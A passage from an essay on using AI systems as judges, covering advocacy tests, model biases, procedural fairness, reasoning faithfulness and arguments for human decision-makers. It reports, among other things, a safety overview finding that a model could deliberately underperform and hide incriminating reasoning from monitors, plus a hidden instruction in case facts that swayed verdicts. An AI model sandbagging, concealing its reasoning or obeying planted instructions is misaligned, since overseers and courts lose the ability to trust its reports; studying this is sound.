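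To find out which of these moved the models, Suttle and Lillis gave some of the advocates a summary of the arguments that real lawyers had made in the case. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should help them catch up. Advocate models with the summary won more often against the same model without it in all eight pairings, though mostly by small margins. But the gap between strong and weak advocates hardly narrowed, so much of the strong advocates' advantage must lie in how they develop and present a point. Some of that is still substance, because a well-developed argument can make clear why a point matters.

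Two law graduates also compared pairs of the arguments. Both graduates and the judge models rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the models put GPT-4o last, so the models may be responding to something that lawyers don't value. The graduates are a weak benchmark, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

In simulated trials, Chen, Li and colleagues found that making the plaintiff a stronger advocate brought the judgments closer to those of the real courts, while making the defendant stronger moved them further away. The researchers suggest that a clear plaintiff helps the judge understand what the case is about. Another possible explanation is that plaintiffs won most of the real cases. If so, a judge model that gives in to plaintiffs would score well without understanding the cases any better.

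Neither study proves that LLMs are easier to sway than people, because neither included human judges. Rich parties have always hired better advocates, presumably because they help persuade human judges too. LLMs might even reduce this inequality, since the tenant can use the same model as the landlord's lawyers. A court could also have software rewrite both sides' submissions in the same plain style before the judge sees them, though the rewriting might omit important facts, such as the burst pipe.

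### Victims, doctors and a professor from Yale

A party's identity can also influence a judge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 for two such biases, using short invented stories that differed in a single detail.

The first bias is the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The classmate's behaviour reveals nothing about Lucia's honesty. Yet in earlier research, people rated the moral character of an equivalent person about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when she was a victim. The models' ratings rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points. In court, this bias could lead to circular reasoning. A judge who finds a tenant more credible by assuming that the landlord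 wronged her has already assumed part of what the court must decide.

The second bias is the halo effect, in which prestige in one respect influences unrelated judgements. The models mostly did better than people. Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale shifted their ratings of how likely a death sentence was by at most 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 in research on people. In a discrimination case, the models made a prestigious company pay between about 1.6 and 3 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with a human benchmark of three times. For the same embezzlement, DeepSeek gave a doctor a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist's, while two of the other models gave the doctor a slightly shorter one.

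Liu also tested whether models rate a sexual assault victim less favourably if the victim had at first consented to intimacy, as people tend to. She reports no such penalty, but only two of the five models rated both versions of the story. Those two gave the victim the maximum score each time, so the test couldn't detect much.

The variation was very large, though it worries me less than it might in a human court, because a machine can at least repeat its work. In the discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anything from 20 million to 325 million dollars. Ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from three to nine out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused to answer, which a court isn't allowed to do. Liu collected only ten valid answers per story and model, so the averages are rough, but ten are enough to show that software doesn't always give the same answer to the same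 case. A court could reduce the noise by running the model fifty times and taking the middle result, but any bias would remain.

In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o was deciding a point of law, and a sympathetic defendant did not sway it. The later models in Liu's study favoured victims, but they were rating somebody's character. Judges do both, and a model that follows precedent strictly may still be lenient towards Lucia.

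### A day in robot court

Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the fairness of its result. Psychologists study it by asking people how fair they found a procedure. People reliably give higher ratings when they have a chance to speak and when they receive an explanation of the decision. They value speaking partly because they might influence the result, but it often raises their ratings even when their views have little effect, provided they feel that somebody took them seriously and that the hearing was not a sham. People who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept its decision when they lose.

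Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked whether people would find a machine's procedure fair. In September 2020 they had 1,710 Americans read about a decision that always went against a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, kept in jail until his trial on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter. They also varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from one to seven.

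They rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower on average. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.30 points, and a decision that people could follow raised them by 0.31. If the two effects simply add up, a machine that offered both would be rated higher than a human judge only if the human offered neither, because human judges gain points for these things too. So the result is most encouraging for the use of machines where people now get a rushed human decision on paper.

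The size of the gap didn't differ significantly between the three stories, even though one involved manslaughter and another a dispute over a smudged lens. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants marked the algorithm down mainly because they thought it was less accurate and less thorough, and to a lesser extent because they thought it couldn't understand John. If that is right, good evidence of accuracy could shrink the gap.

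However, the participants were reading about John, and someone who has just lost her own home may see things differently. They also answered two years before ChatGPT came out. The hearing before the algorithm was also strange, because John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his "credibility and emotions". The story presented this assessment as an advantage, but the research on lie detection gives no reason to think it would be one.

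Newer experiments have found the same gap. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI system or a human working with AI. Participants rated the AI judge as less fair in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved, but rated the human working with AI much like a human alone. In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach asked 4,250 participants to consider decisions by public authorities and found that giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer.

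### Feeling heard when nobody listens

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of the same question, by the three robot-court researchers and two others. It showed 7,651 participants decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

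A government that wants to automate its courts cheaply could leave the decisions to software, pay someone to glance at them, and lose hardly any public approval. The researchers call this danger "human-washing", where a token human makes a bad automated process look legitimate.

Suppose the tenant speaks for ten minutes to a judge who has already signed a machine's draft and won't change it. She goes home satisfied, and on a questionnaire she might rate this hearing as highly as a real one. But it failed at both purposes of a hearing, because her account of the phone call couldn't correct the findings and nobody treated her as a person with something to say about her own case. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote, thinks that legal procedures show people respect by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". A judge who lets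 the tenant talk when the result is already fixed only pretends to show her that respect. If she found out, she would probably be angrier than if there had been no hearing.

A tenant's satisfaction with her hearing matters because people who feel fairly treated are more willing to comply, but it can't show whether anyone listened to her. A better test is whether a different statement could have led to a different decision. Some machine hearings could pass this test, which some human hearings fail. A court can also rerun a case many times with and without the tenant's statement when a machine decides it, which is impossible with a human judge. If the statement makes no difference in any tenant's case, the hearings are a sham.

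Passing the test would show that the tenant's words can affect the result, but not that anyone had understood them. People disagree about whether a machine can understand them, and whether that matters as long as it responds correctly. The tenant can't run the test herself, so she can only read the judgment and see whether it deals with what she said about the phone call.

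## Giving reasons for a decision

Suppose the judge orders the tenant to pay the full 2,400 euros because she never reported the broken heating in writing. The tenant can at least see why she lost, and next time the boiler fails she will send a letter. She can also see what to challenge. An appeal court can see straight away from the reasons that the judge overlooked the landlord's assurance that a call would be enough. If the judge had given no reasons, the court would have to try the whole case again to find out whether the judge had made a mistake.

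Reasons also matter to people outside the case. If the appeal court rules that a landlord who invites a phone call can't later insist on a letter, other landlords have to take notice, because courts try to treat like cases alike and, in many countries, must follow the reasoning of higher courts. Landlords could not learn this rule from an unexplained order to pay 1,440 euros. Writing down reasons also makes judges check their own thinking. A judge who has to explain in writing why she disbelieved the tenant may notice that her only real reason was the tenant's rudeness.

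An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Suppose the tenant lost on two grounds, the missing letter and the judge's view that 15 degrees is warm enough, but the judgment mentions only the letter. If she writes the letter next winter, she will still lose. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) makes the same point about LLMs, arguing that their explanations of refused requests can accurately reflect the rules without showing the person how to change the result.

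Courts also make many decisions without giving reasons. Juries give none, and busy judges settle many procedural questions in one line. According to Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), trial judges in Pennsylvania have to write an opinion only after someone appeals, and they tend to end it by telling the higher court to affirm their order. Such an opinion helps the appeal court, but the judge writes it too late for it to constrain the decision.

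### Two answers to "why?"

Someone who asks why a judge reduced a tenant's rent by 40 percent may want to know what caused her to do it or what justifies it. She may have once spent a winter in a cold flat, or just read another judgment with that figure in it. Neither would entitle the tenant to a reduction, even if it did influence her. The justification might be that the heating was off for three months, the flat was at 15 degrees, and other courts have allowed similar reductions. That justification may be excellent even if she thought of it only when she began to write. A judgment has to contain a justification, and most readers assume that it also describes, at least roughly, how the judge reached her decision.

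Computer scientists draw a related distinction between plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its answer. According to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), unfaithful explanations are especially worrying in law because they can make a biased or arbitrary decision look principled.

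### Volokh's blind competition

Volokh, an American law professor, thinks that a decision should be judged only by its justification. He argues that we want sound decisions from judges, and that a judge's oath or inner reasoning is valuable only because it helps to produce them. Lawyers disagree about what makes a decision correct, but expert readers can say whether an opinion persuaded them. He also argues that a machine only has to be as good as the people it would replace.

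Volokh proposes a competition in which a program and, say, ten average judges each decide the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's, Volokh would consider it good enough to decide cases. He would first have it draft opinions for human judges, then let it decide cases once they almost never had to correct its drafts. For disputed facts, he wants a different test that uses recorded testimony from cases in which the truth is known.

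A program that can argue for either side could simply write an opinion for every possible result, such as 2,400 euros or 1,440 euros, and then choose the result with the most persuasive opinion. Volokh says the program should give reasons that support its decision, but he deliberately doesn't ask it to explain why it reached that decision.

A blind test keeps a judge's status and reputation from influencing the panel, and a machine could give full reasons where a human judge now writes one line. But an opinion can persuade because it leaves something out. A panel that read only the opinions wouldn't notice that the thermometer photograph was missing, so it needs the whole file, which makes the test expensive. LLMs are not yet a safe substitute for the panel. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared how LLMs and a legal expert rated the reasons that software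 had extracted from human rights cases. In a sample of only 30 documents, the expert's ratings were stable, while the LLMs' ratings of the same document often differed from one another.

Persuasion also depends on skill, as Suttle and Lillis found with their LLM judges. Volokh expects retired judges to resist mere rhetoric after decades of listening to it, and they probably would resist cruder rhetoric. But in appeals that divide experienced judges, a panel's vote may depend more on who sat on the panel than on which opinion was right.

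### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, accepts for the sake of argument Volokh's machine, whose opinions are indistinguishable from a good judge's, but still rejects it. He imagines a monster that knows every statistical pattern in existing texts and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. It orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why he should pay, the only true answer it can give is that certain patterns of letters in some texts go with certain patterns in others, which doesn't give Tom a reason to pay. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market without this problem, because a forecast rests on correlations and doesn't tell anyone what they ought to do.

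The argument has three premises:

1. Human decisions can easily rest at least partly on something normative, such as a rule about what people ought to do.
2. A decision that rests on nothing normative is undesirable, even if someone can justify it afterwards.
3. The decisions of AI systems, present or future, rest only on correlations.

The first premise is very easy to satisfy, since even a judge who applies a rule mechanically satisfies it. To support the second, Ebrahimi Afrouzi points to hard cases in which several results are defensible. He argues that the chosen result is then right partly because it was decided on the basis of reasons, and that a result a machine reaches by correlation lacks this justification. He accepts that his argument also counts against existing practices, such as payment orders that a judge copies from software.

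The third premise is the weakest. Ebrahimi Afrouzi supports it by arguing that an AI system which "decides" is really predicting what humans would regard as correct. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now also reward models for correctly answering problems that a program can check, so models no longer learn only by imitation.

He also has to explain why a brain, which runs on chemistry, can follow a rule when a program that runs on statistics can't. He answers that human reasoning can't be reduced to brain activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the electrical activity in its circuits. That may be true, but it is a large claim about minds and machines, and he says elsewhere that his argument assumes nothing about how brains work. Someone could reply that a model's statistics are also only the lower level, and that the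 model may follow the written-notice rule at a higher one. Part of this disagreement can be tested, because a decision that is really based on a rule should change when the rule changes.

### Must a human write the reasons?

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, tries to derive a limit on automation from the duty to give reasons. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification that is specific to their case and open to review. In his view, a statistical system can't supply this justification, however accurate it is, because it produces correlations. He would allow software to support a decision, as long as a human does the reasoning that takes legal effect.

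A legal duty to give reasons doesn't by itself determine who must write them, so the claim that a human must do so needs a separate argument. One could argue that somebody has to answer for the judgment, but then the case for a human author depends mostly on accountability, not on the duty to give reasons.

De Oliveira's point about correlations also applies better to software that produces a score than to an LLM that drafts reasons. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court in 2016 let judges consult a COMPAS score at sentencing but required them to give independent grounds for the sentence. That requirement is a sensible safeguard for a bare score, but an LLM's draft already contains grounds, and they may be about this particular tenant and phone call. A judge who has just read them will find it hard to say which of her own grounds are independent.

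His criterion would change how courts judge some existing tools. A judge who uses FraUKe, the Frankfurt tool for air-passenger claims, decides the case herself. But if she leaves its stock passages unedited, it is doubtful whether she has authored the reasons.

### The judge's hunch

The strongest reply to both critics is that human judges may not decide for the reasons they write either. The legal realists, a group of American lawyers active mostly in the 1920s and 1930s, stressed this. In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described how he studied a case, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He gave the reasoning later, in the opinion. Volokh agrees. He writes that people react because of the real neural nets in their brains, and then offer explanations that they hope will persuade. Probably none of the judges influenced by a sympathetic war-crimes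 defendant would have named sympathy as a ground.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that if judges have no real reasons, that is a problem for human courts and hardly an argument for machines. That is true, but if judges and machines both lack real reasons, the lack can't be a ground for preferring one to the other. He does think people can reason well enough to tell clearly better results from worse ones in advance. He finds juries harder to deal with, since they decide serious cases and keep their reasons secret, and he offers only tentative answers, such as that jurors settle facts rather than law.

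A judge who starts from a hunch can still be answerable to her reasons, however, because sometimes the opinion "won't write". Suppose she has decided against a tenant and is explaining why a phone call can't count as notice. She then reaches last year's burst pipe, which the landlord repaired after a phone call. She tries two ways round it, believes neither, and changes the result. Her difficulty in writing the opinion warned her that her first decision might be wrong. An LLM that can produce a fluent opinion for every possible result, as Volokh's design requires, doesn't get that warning from the writing. It could compare the opinions afterwards, but this would serve the same purpose only if the comparison gave proper weight to the burst pipe. Human judges don't always get the warning either, since in a split appeal the majority and the dissenters all manage to write their opinions.

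A written reason also commits the judge to follow it in later cases or explain why they differ. If she holds that an invited phone call counts as notice, tenants will cite that holding the next year. An LLM doesn't remember its last case unless the court gives it the judgment, but a court can check in an afternoon whether it would stick to its reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training LLMs to be consistent with themselves, describes a test in which the court changes the factor that the model called decisive and checks whether the new decision is the one that the model's reasoning implies. Developers could also train models to pass this test.

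A human judge is not clearly easier to question than an LLM. Volokh believes that most judges decline to discuss why they decided particular cases. Judges on a panel do have to convince their colleagues, who can ask awkward questions before the judgment comes out. An LLM will answer questions at any time, but it generates each answer anew, and the answer is not guaranteed to describe what drove the decision. The LLM may also abandon its decision, as some of Suttle and Lillis's models did. In the lecture reported by UChicago News, Posner says one obstacle to AI judges is that the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced their decisions.

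### What moves a model's answer

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and checking whether the model switches to B and whether its written reasoning mentions the remark. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which even advanced reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced them. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study, limited to one type of hint, in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones. In a court, the unmentioned hint might be the tenant's foreign surname. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident.

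Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven models on legal material. In one experiment, they kept the facts of a human rights case the same but asked first whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention, on private and family life, and then whether it had violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. Across all their tasks, the models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 percent of answers, but on this pair of articles the verdict changed in only 31 to 59 percent of cases.

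Even a perfect model wouldn't score 100 percent on this test. Each model got 30 cases, 15 of them positive. If those 15 were violations of Article 8 and none of the 30 cases involved a violation of Article 3, the correct verdict would change in exactly half of them. Sadhu and colleagues recognise the problem and report that the gap remained when they used only cases whose correct answers differed. Their lowest figures, between 0 and 22 percent, come from a task in which they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone, a change that would often leave a careful lawyer's answer the same too.

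Two other results are more worrying. Rewording the question without changing its meaning reversed 14 to 23 percent of the verdicts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the law was instability. When the researchers hid a fake "registry note" in the facts with an instruction to find a violation, five models found one in 73 to 96 percent of cases. Some of those verdicts, but hardly all, would have been the same without the note. The researchers work for a company, Lexsi Labs, and the models they tested were fairly small, with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). A court would probably use a stronger model and would want to run the same test on it.

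Du and colleagues examined individual steps of reasoning, mostly in mathematics and with even smaller models. They restarted a solution 50 times from each step to see how often the model reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence about checking for errors changed nothing, but a later, almost identical sentence led the model to a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Other LLMs that read such solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but much less well than was possible.

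Another of the researchers' findings seems to fit the realists' view. When they switched on a model's longer "thinking" mode, the share of responses in which it was likely to be right from the first step rose from 24 to 61 percent. Most of the improvement came from these good first hunches, and little came from answers the model worked out along the way. Yet the sign error shows that writing out the reasoning can sometimes correct a model, as it can a judge. On the hardest problems, nearly every solution contained at least one step that made a difference.

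A court might keep the model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering, as a record of how it reached a judgment. That record may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, released in September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, which no court would do. OpenAI also found no evidence of reasoning hidden in code and says Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, but it has little reason to exaggerate the weakness it does report.

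Astra also uses looped transformers, in which a model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it produces any text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors who might take the technique so far that people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

An appeal court can do much of its job without knowing what caused a judgment. It can check whether the judgment describes a lease clause accurately and whether the reasons support the result, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The court can't tell from the text alone that a tenant's surname changed the result, but if a machine made the decision, the court can rerun it with a different surname. That test is better evidence than any explanation the model might give for its decision.

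### An LLM as a dictionary

Some judges also use LLMs' answers in the reasons they give for their own decisions. Judge Newsom asked an LLM about "landscaping" in one case, then asked several about the phrase "physically restrained" in a second case and compared their answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how another American judge, Joshua Deahl, asked an LLM whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day (about 37 degrees Celsius). Supporters think that LLMs reflect how most people use words better than a judge's intuition or choice of dictionary does. Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2023) adds that using LLMs could make accurate readings of contracts cheaper, which would help people who can't afford a long dispute.

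James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein reply in *Generative Misinterpretation* that the method lacks both reliability and evidence that it measures the right thing. Small changes to the question can reverse the answer, and they compare such experiments to a survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. Stable answers would not be enough, because asking many breakfast-cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun's surface would also give a very stable average, but only of what cereal buyers believe. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) checked this second point by comparing models with people who had answered similar questions of legal interpretation, and found at best a moderate correlation. That is less encouraging than Patel and colleagues' results on reasonable quantities, so a model's success with one kind of question is a poor guide to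 its success with another.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein also object to treating a persuasive opinion as proof of a principled process. They argue that we value computer code for what it does, but a judgment has authority because somebody worked from the legal materials to the conclusion. This objection applies to people who infer from a convincing LLM opinion that the model must have reasoned well. It doesn't refute Volokh, who never claims that the process was principled and denies that this matters.

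If a judge writes that she asked an LLM what "landscaping" means, the losing side can ask other models the same question, reword it, and show the appeal court any answers that differ. Newsom made that possible by publishing what he had done. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on such tools without always acknowledging it, and a party can't challenge a reason that the judgment doesn't mention.

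## Responsibility and the claim to a human decision-maker

Imagine two criminal courts, one with human judges and one run by software. Each tries 1,000 people a year for burglary and convicts 800 of them, 16 of whom are innocent. Both courts hear the defendant, give reasons and allow appeals. The automated court convicts a man called Colin and sends him to prison for two years. Does Colin have any complaint that he wouldn't have against the human court?

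Colin can't complain that he ran a higher risk of a wrong verdict. If he is innocent, he has a terrible grievance, but so do the 16 innocent people the human court convicted. The example therefore removes what seems to be people's main reason for rating machine judges lower, since participants in the robot-court experiment mostly doubted that the algorithm was accurate and thorough. Any remaining complaint has to be about something that human courts actually provide and owe to Colin himself, not just something other people find reassuring.

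### Could the judge end up in the dock?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their answer on what they call role-reversibility. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People govern themselves only if those who judge could also be judged.
2. A human judge or juror could one day be the defendant.
3. A machine never could.

On this view, Colin's conviction isn't an act of self-government, even if it is accurate, because nobody who took part in it could think "there but for the grace of God go I". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. The criminal jury is the clearest example of judgement by people who could find themselves in the defendant's place, although they concede that this idea did not, in any strong sense, inspire juries historically.

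The second premise is true of burglary but doubtful elsewhere. A judge who orders a foreigner's deportation is normally a citizen who cannot be deported herself, yet few people think this alone makes the order illegitimate. One could loosen the premise to require only that the judge be subject to some court for something, but then she may have very little in common with the person she is judging.

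In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) disputes the first premise instead. He accepts that role reversal may be necessary while humans are judging, but argues that it serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end might be restraint, because a juror who can imagine being on trial herself will want solid evidence. The people who write an AI judge's instructions can also imagine being on trial, since it may one day judge them.

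Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) insist in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that there is a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become better by every measure of results. If they mean that self-government just is people judging one another, then nothing can substitute for human judgement, and the argument will probably not convince anyone who doesn't already share that ideal.

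They add that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. One of the philosophers they draw on is Seneca. He wrote his essay on mercy for the emperor Nero, whom no Roman court could have put on trial, so Seneca can't have thought that only people who might stand trial can be merciful. (The Senate did eventually condemn Nero, which helps the argument a little.)

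It is also hard for Colin to complain that he was denied mercy, because on most accounts nobody is entitled to it. He could at most complain that nobody in the automated court was able to show him any. A programmer could tell the software to shorten certain sentences, but most defenders of mercy would call that a more lenient rule, not mercy. If the human court's mercy regularly leads to shorter sentences, the two courts differ in their results, and Colin can object to that difference.

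### The weight of a verdict

In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues that convicting someone ought to trouble the people who do it. She describes jurors as connected to the defendant, the victim and everyone else the crime affected. They have to decide even though they might hurt an innocent person. A machine can report how much uncertainty there is, but jurors have to work out what kind of doubt they have, and whether they should talk for longer or the evidence is too thin. In her view, they accept responsibility for the punishment by going through this process.

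Chakravarti relies on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the "reasonable doubt" standard to medieval Christians. They were afraid to serve as jurors because they believed judgement and punishment belonged to God. Whitman suggests that the rule of unanimity later gave jurors "moral comfort", since twelve people could share the responsibility.

This history also supports an objection to her argument. If the law has spent centuries making verdicts easier to bear for the people who deliver them, it is odd to say that the defendant is owed someone who bears that burden. A machine would only continue the process by removing the burden entirely. She could reply that sharing a burden among twelve people is very different from giving it to nobody.

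Her argument does identify something that matters to defendants. Suppose a human jury convicts Colin after four minutes, having barely discussed the evidence, and happens to be right. The jurors have still wronged him, because they didn't take him seriously. But taking him seriously seems to consist mainly in what the jurors do, such as going back over the alibi and asking whether somebody else could have had the key. Software could do this at greater length than any jury. It presumably can't lie awake afterwards, as a juror might, but it is hard to see why Colin should be entitled to that.

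The argument also doesn't apply to every decision. Speeding fines don't seem to require anyone's anguish. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, recalls debating at school whether speed cameras could ever work, when the prevailing view was that people would never accept them. The judge in our rent claim has to be careful, but she isn't condemning anyone.

### Who answers for it?

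Another argument starts from the fact that developers keep replacing their models. The unreviewed preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* calls this the versioning problem, and its reasoning is roughly this:

1. Only someone who continues to exist can owe another person anything.
2. A human judge continues to exist, with the same conscience that decided the case.
3. A model does not, because its developer may retrain or replace it before the appeal.

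The preprint concludes that nobody in the automated court can owe Colin an answer: "You cannot bind a ghost." It draws a parallel with medieval landowners who transferred land to a friend to hold for someone else's benefit. The English Court of Chancery enforced the arrangement against the friend personally, because his conscience was bound. The preprint rejects the functionalist reply, which it associates with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Functionalists hold that something is a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

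The third premise describes how companies currently run their models, but a court could instead store the exact version that convicted Colin and run it again in ten years, by which time a human judge may have retired or forgotten him. Storing versions would also help with "model drift", the problem that a model may change in ways its designers would find alarming. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, but It Can't Replace Them Yet* describes an event at which the former US judge Katherine Forrest raised this problem.

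If a defendant is owed a decision-maker who will remain to answer for the conviction, many human courts don't provide one. A judge may die before an appeal is heard, and the judgment still stands. In England and the United States, a wrongly convicted person generally can't sue the judge, and jurors don't have to explain their verdicts.

However, Colin can also ask who decided that he was guilty. In a human court, a judge or jury decides, even if they never have to explain why. In the automated court, a company trained the model, a minister bought it, parliament authorised it and a clerk uploaded the file. All of them can truthfully say that they decided nothing about Colin. This is probably his best complaint, because a human court always contains somebody who knew about his case, could have acquitted him and chose not to.

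The law can make a person answerable for a machine's decisions. According to Briggs, Brazilian judges who use a commercial LLM are personally and entirely responsible for the resulting decisions, but they carry no equivalent liability when they use a tool the courts have approved. A state that automated its criminal courts could likewise name an official who must apologise for wrongful convictions, arrange compensation and resign if there are too many, which would be more than most human courts offer. But that official would be answering for the system as a whole, much as a minister answers for the prisons, and would not have considered whether any particular defendant was guilty.

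### Lord Briggs's democratic question

Briggs calls the choice between judges and software the "democratic question" and would leave it to the public. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would for now want a human where liberty, a home, access to children or financial ruin is at stake. He also thinks that the line between the two kinds of case may move.

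This gives Colin a complaint if the court's managers introduced the software without asking anybody. The same complaint would apply to a court that kept its human judges for show. Briggs doubts that people would still get what they expect from a human judge if she only approved an AI's plan and reviewed its draft, so he wants complete openness about how much the machine does.

The complaint that automated criminal courts lack democratic authority largely disappears if parliament votes for them after a proper debate. Democratic authority is therefore a poor basis for an individual right. Most voters don't expect to stand trial for burglary, and they might accept a cheap court for people they dislike. Rights to a fair trial exist partly to stop majorities from making that choice.

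Briggs also worries about who owns the AI, and a vote wouldn't remove that worry. Judges in the UK swear to do justice "without fear or favour", and they and the lawyers who appear before them follow professional rules. The companies that own the big AI platforms, most of them American, have taken no such oath and exist to make money. Parliament can authorise a court that depends on such a company, but it may not be able to control what the company changes later. A state could avoid some of this by building its own models, as Brazil's courts are doing, but the government would then own the system that decides cases against it.

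### Huq's case against the right

The most thorough sceptic is the American law professor Aziz Huq. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests four possible justifications for such a right:

- Humans might be more accurate across the population as a whole.
- The person affected has an interest in taking part and in hearing or offering reasons.
- A machine's decision might be badly reasoned, or might fail to treat the person as an individual.
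- Machine decisions might harm people outside the case.

Huq finds that none of the grounds he considers supports a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead an enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, "calibrated" means only that the predicted probabilities are accurate, but Huq must mean more, because he wants the right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

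Insisting on human decisions can make outcomes worse. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 abandoned a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human choices, which found far fewer of them. Huq is also troubled by the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her case is a good argument for letting people ask for a human review, but that is a much smaller demand than having a human decide from the start.

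Huq also observes that the boundary between human and machine decisions is blurred, since people design the software and choose its data. He concludes that claims to a human decision are about when humans get involved, not whether they do. That fits Colin's case well, because many people made decisions that affected him, but all before they had heard of him.

Huq's argument may not apply to Colin, however, because he was writing about tools that predict from large sets of past cases. He thinks these tools are suited to welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing, but not to many of the questions that courts now settle by trial. LLMs, which can at least attempt those questions, came later. Vos also sees a reason to treat courts differently. Someone who thinks a benefits office has treated her unlawfully can go to court, but she has no further recourse after a court's final decision. Vos accepts that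 this argument is weaker against a machine that makes the first decision if a human judge hears appeals.

### Twelve judges in three focus groups

*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on three one-hour focus groups in 2025 that put some of these questions to 12 serving British judges. Five sat in the Supreme Court, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in the county court. They discussed how they work now, what they think AI could do and what they would keep for humans. One of the researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

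One judge, discussing decisions to take children away from their families, could imagine society concluding that it doesn't matter whether AI would do it better, because "we want a decision as a matter of principle made by a human being". The judge presented this as something people might come to say, and gave no further reason for the principle. Others spoke of dignity, and of the catharsis of a trial that lets the loser move on. One of them said that everyone would expect a human to be involved before a court sends somebody to prison.

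Several judges thought the need for a human decision-maker depended on the type of case. One contrasted prison and care orders with a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car. Another pointed out that most of the million and a half small money claims issued each year never reach a judge, and could imagine software resolving many of them. One judge considered human involvement in sentencing for minor offences harmful in most cases, because judges' personal preferences affect the result. The judges also showed some awareness that expectations might change after 15 years of AI decisions in the rest of life.

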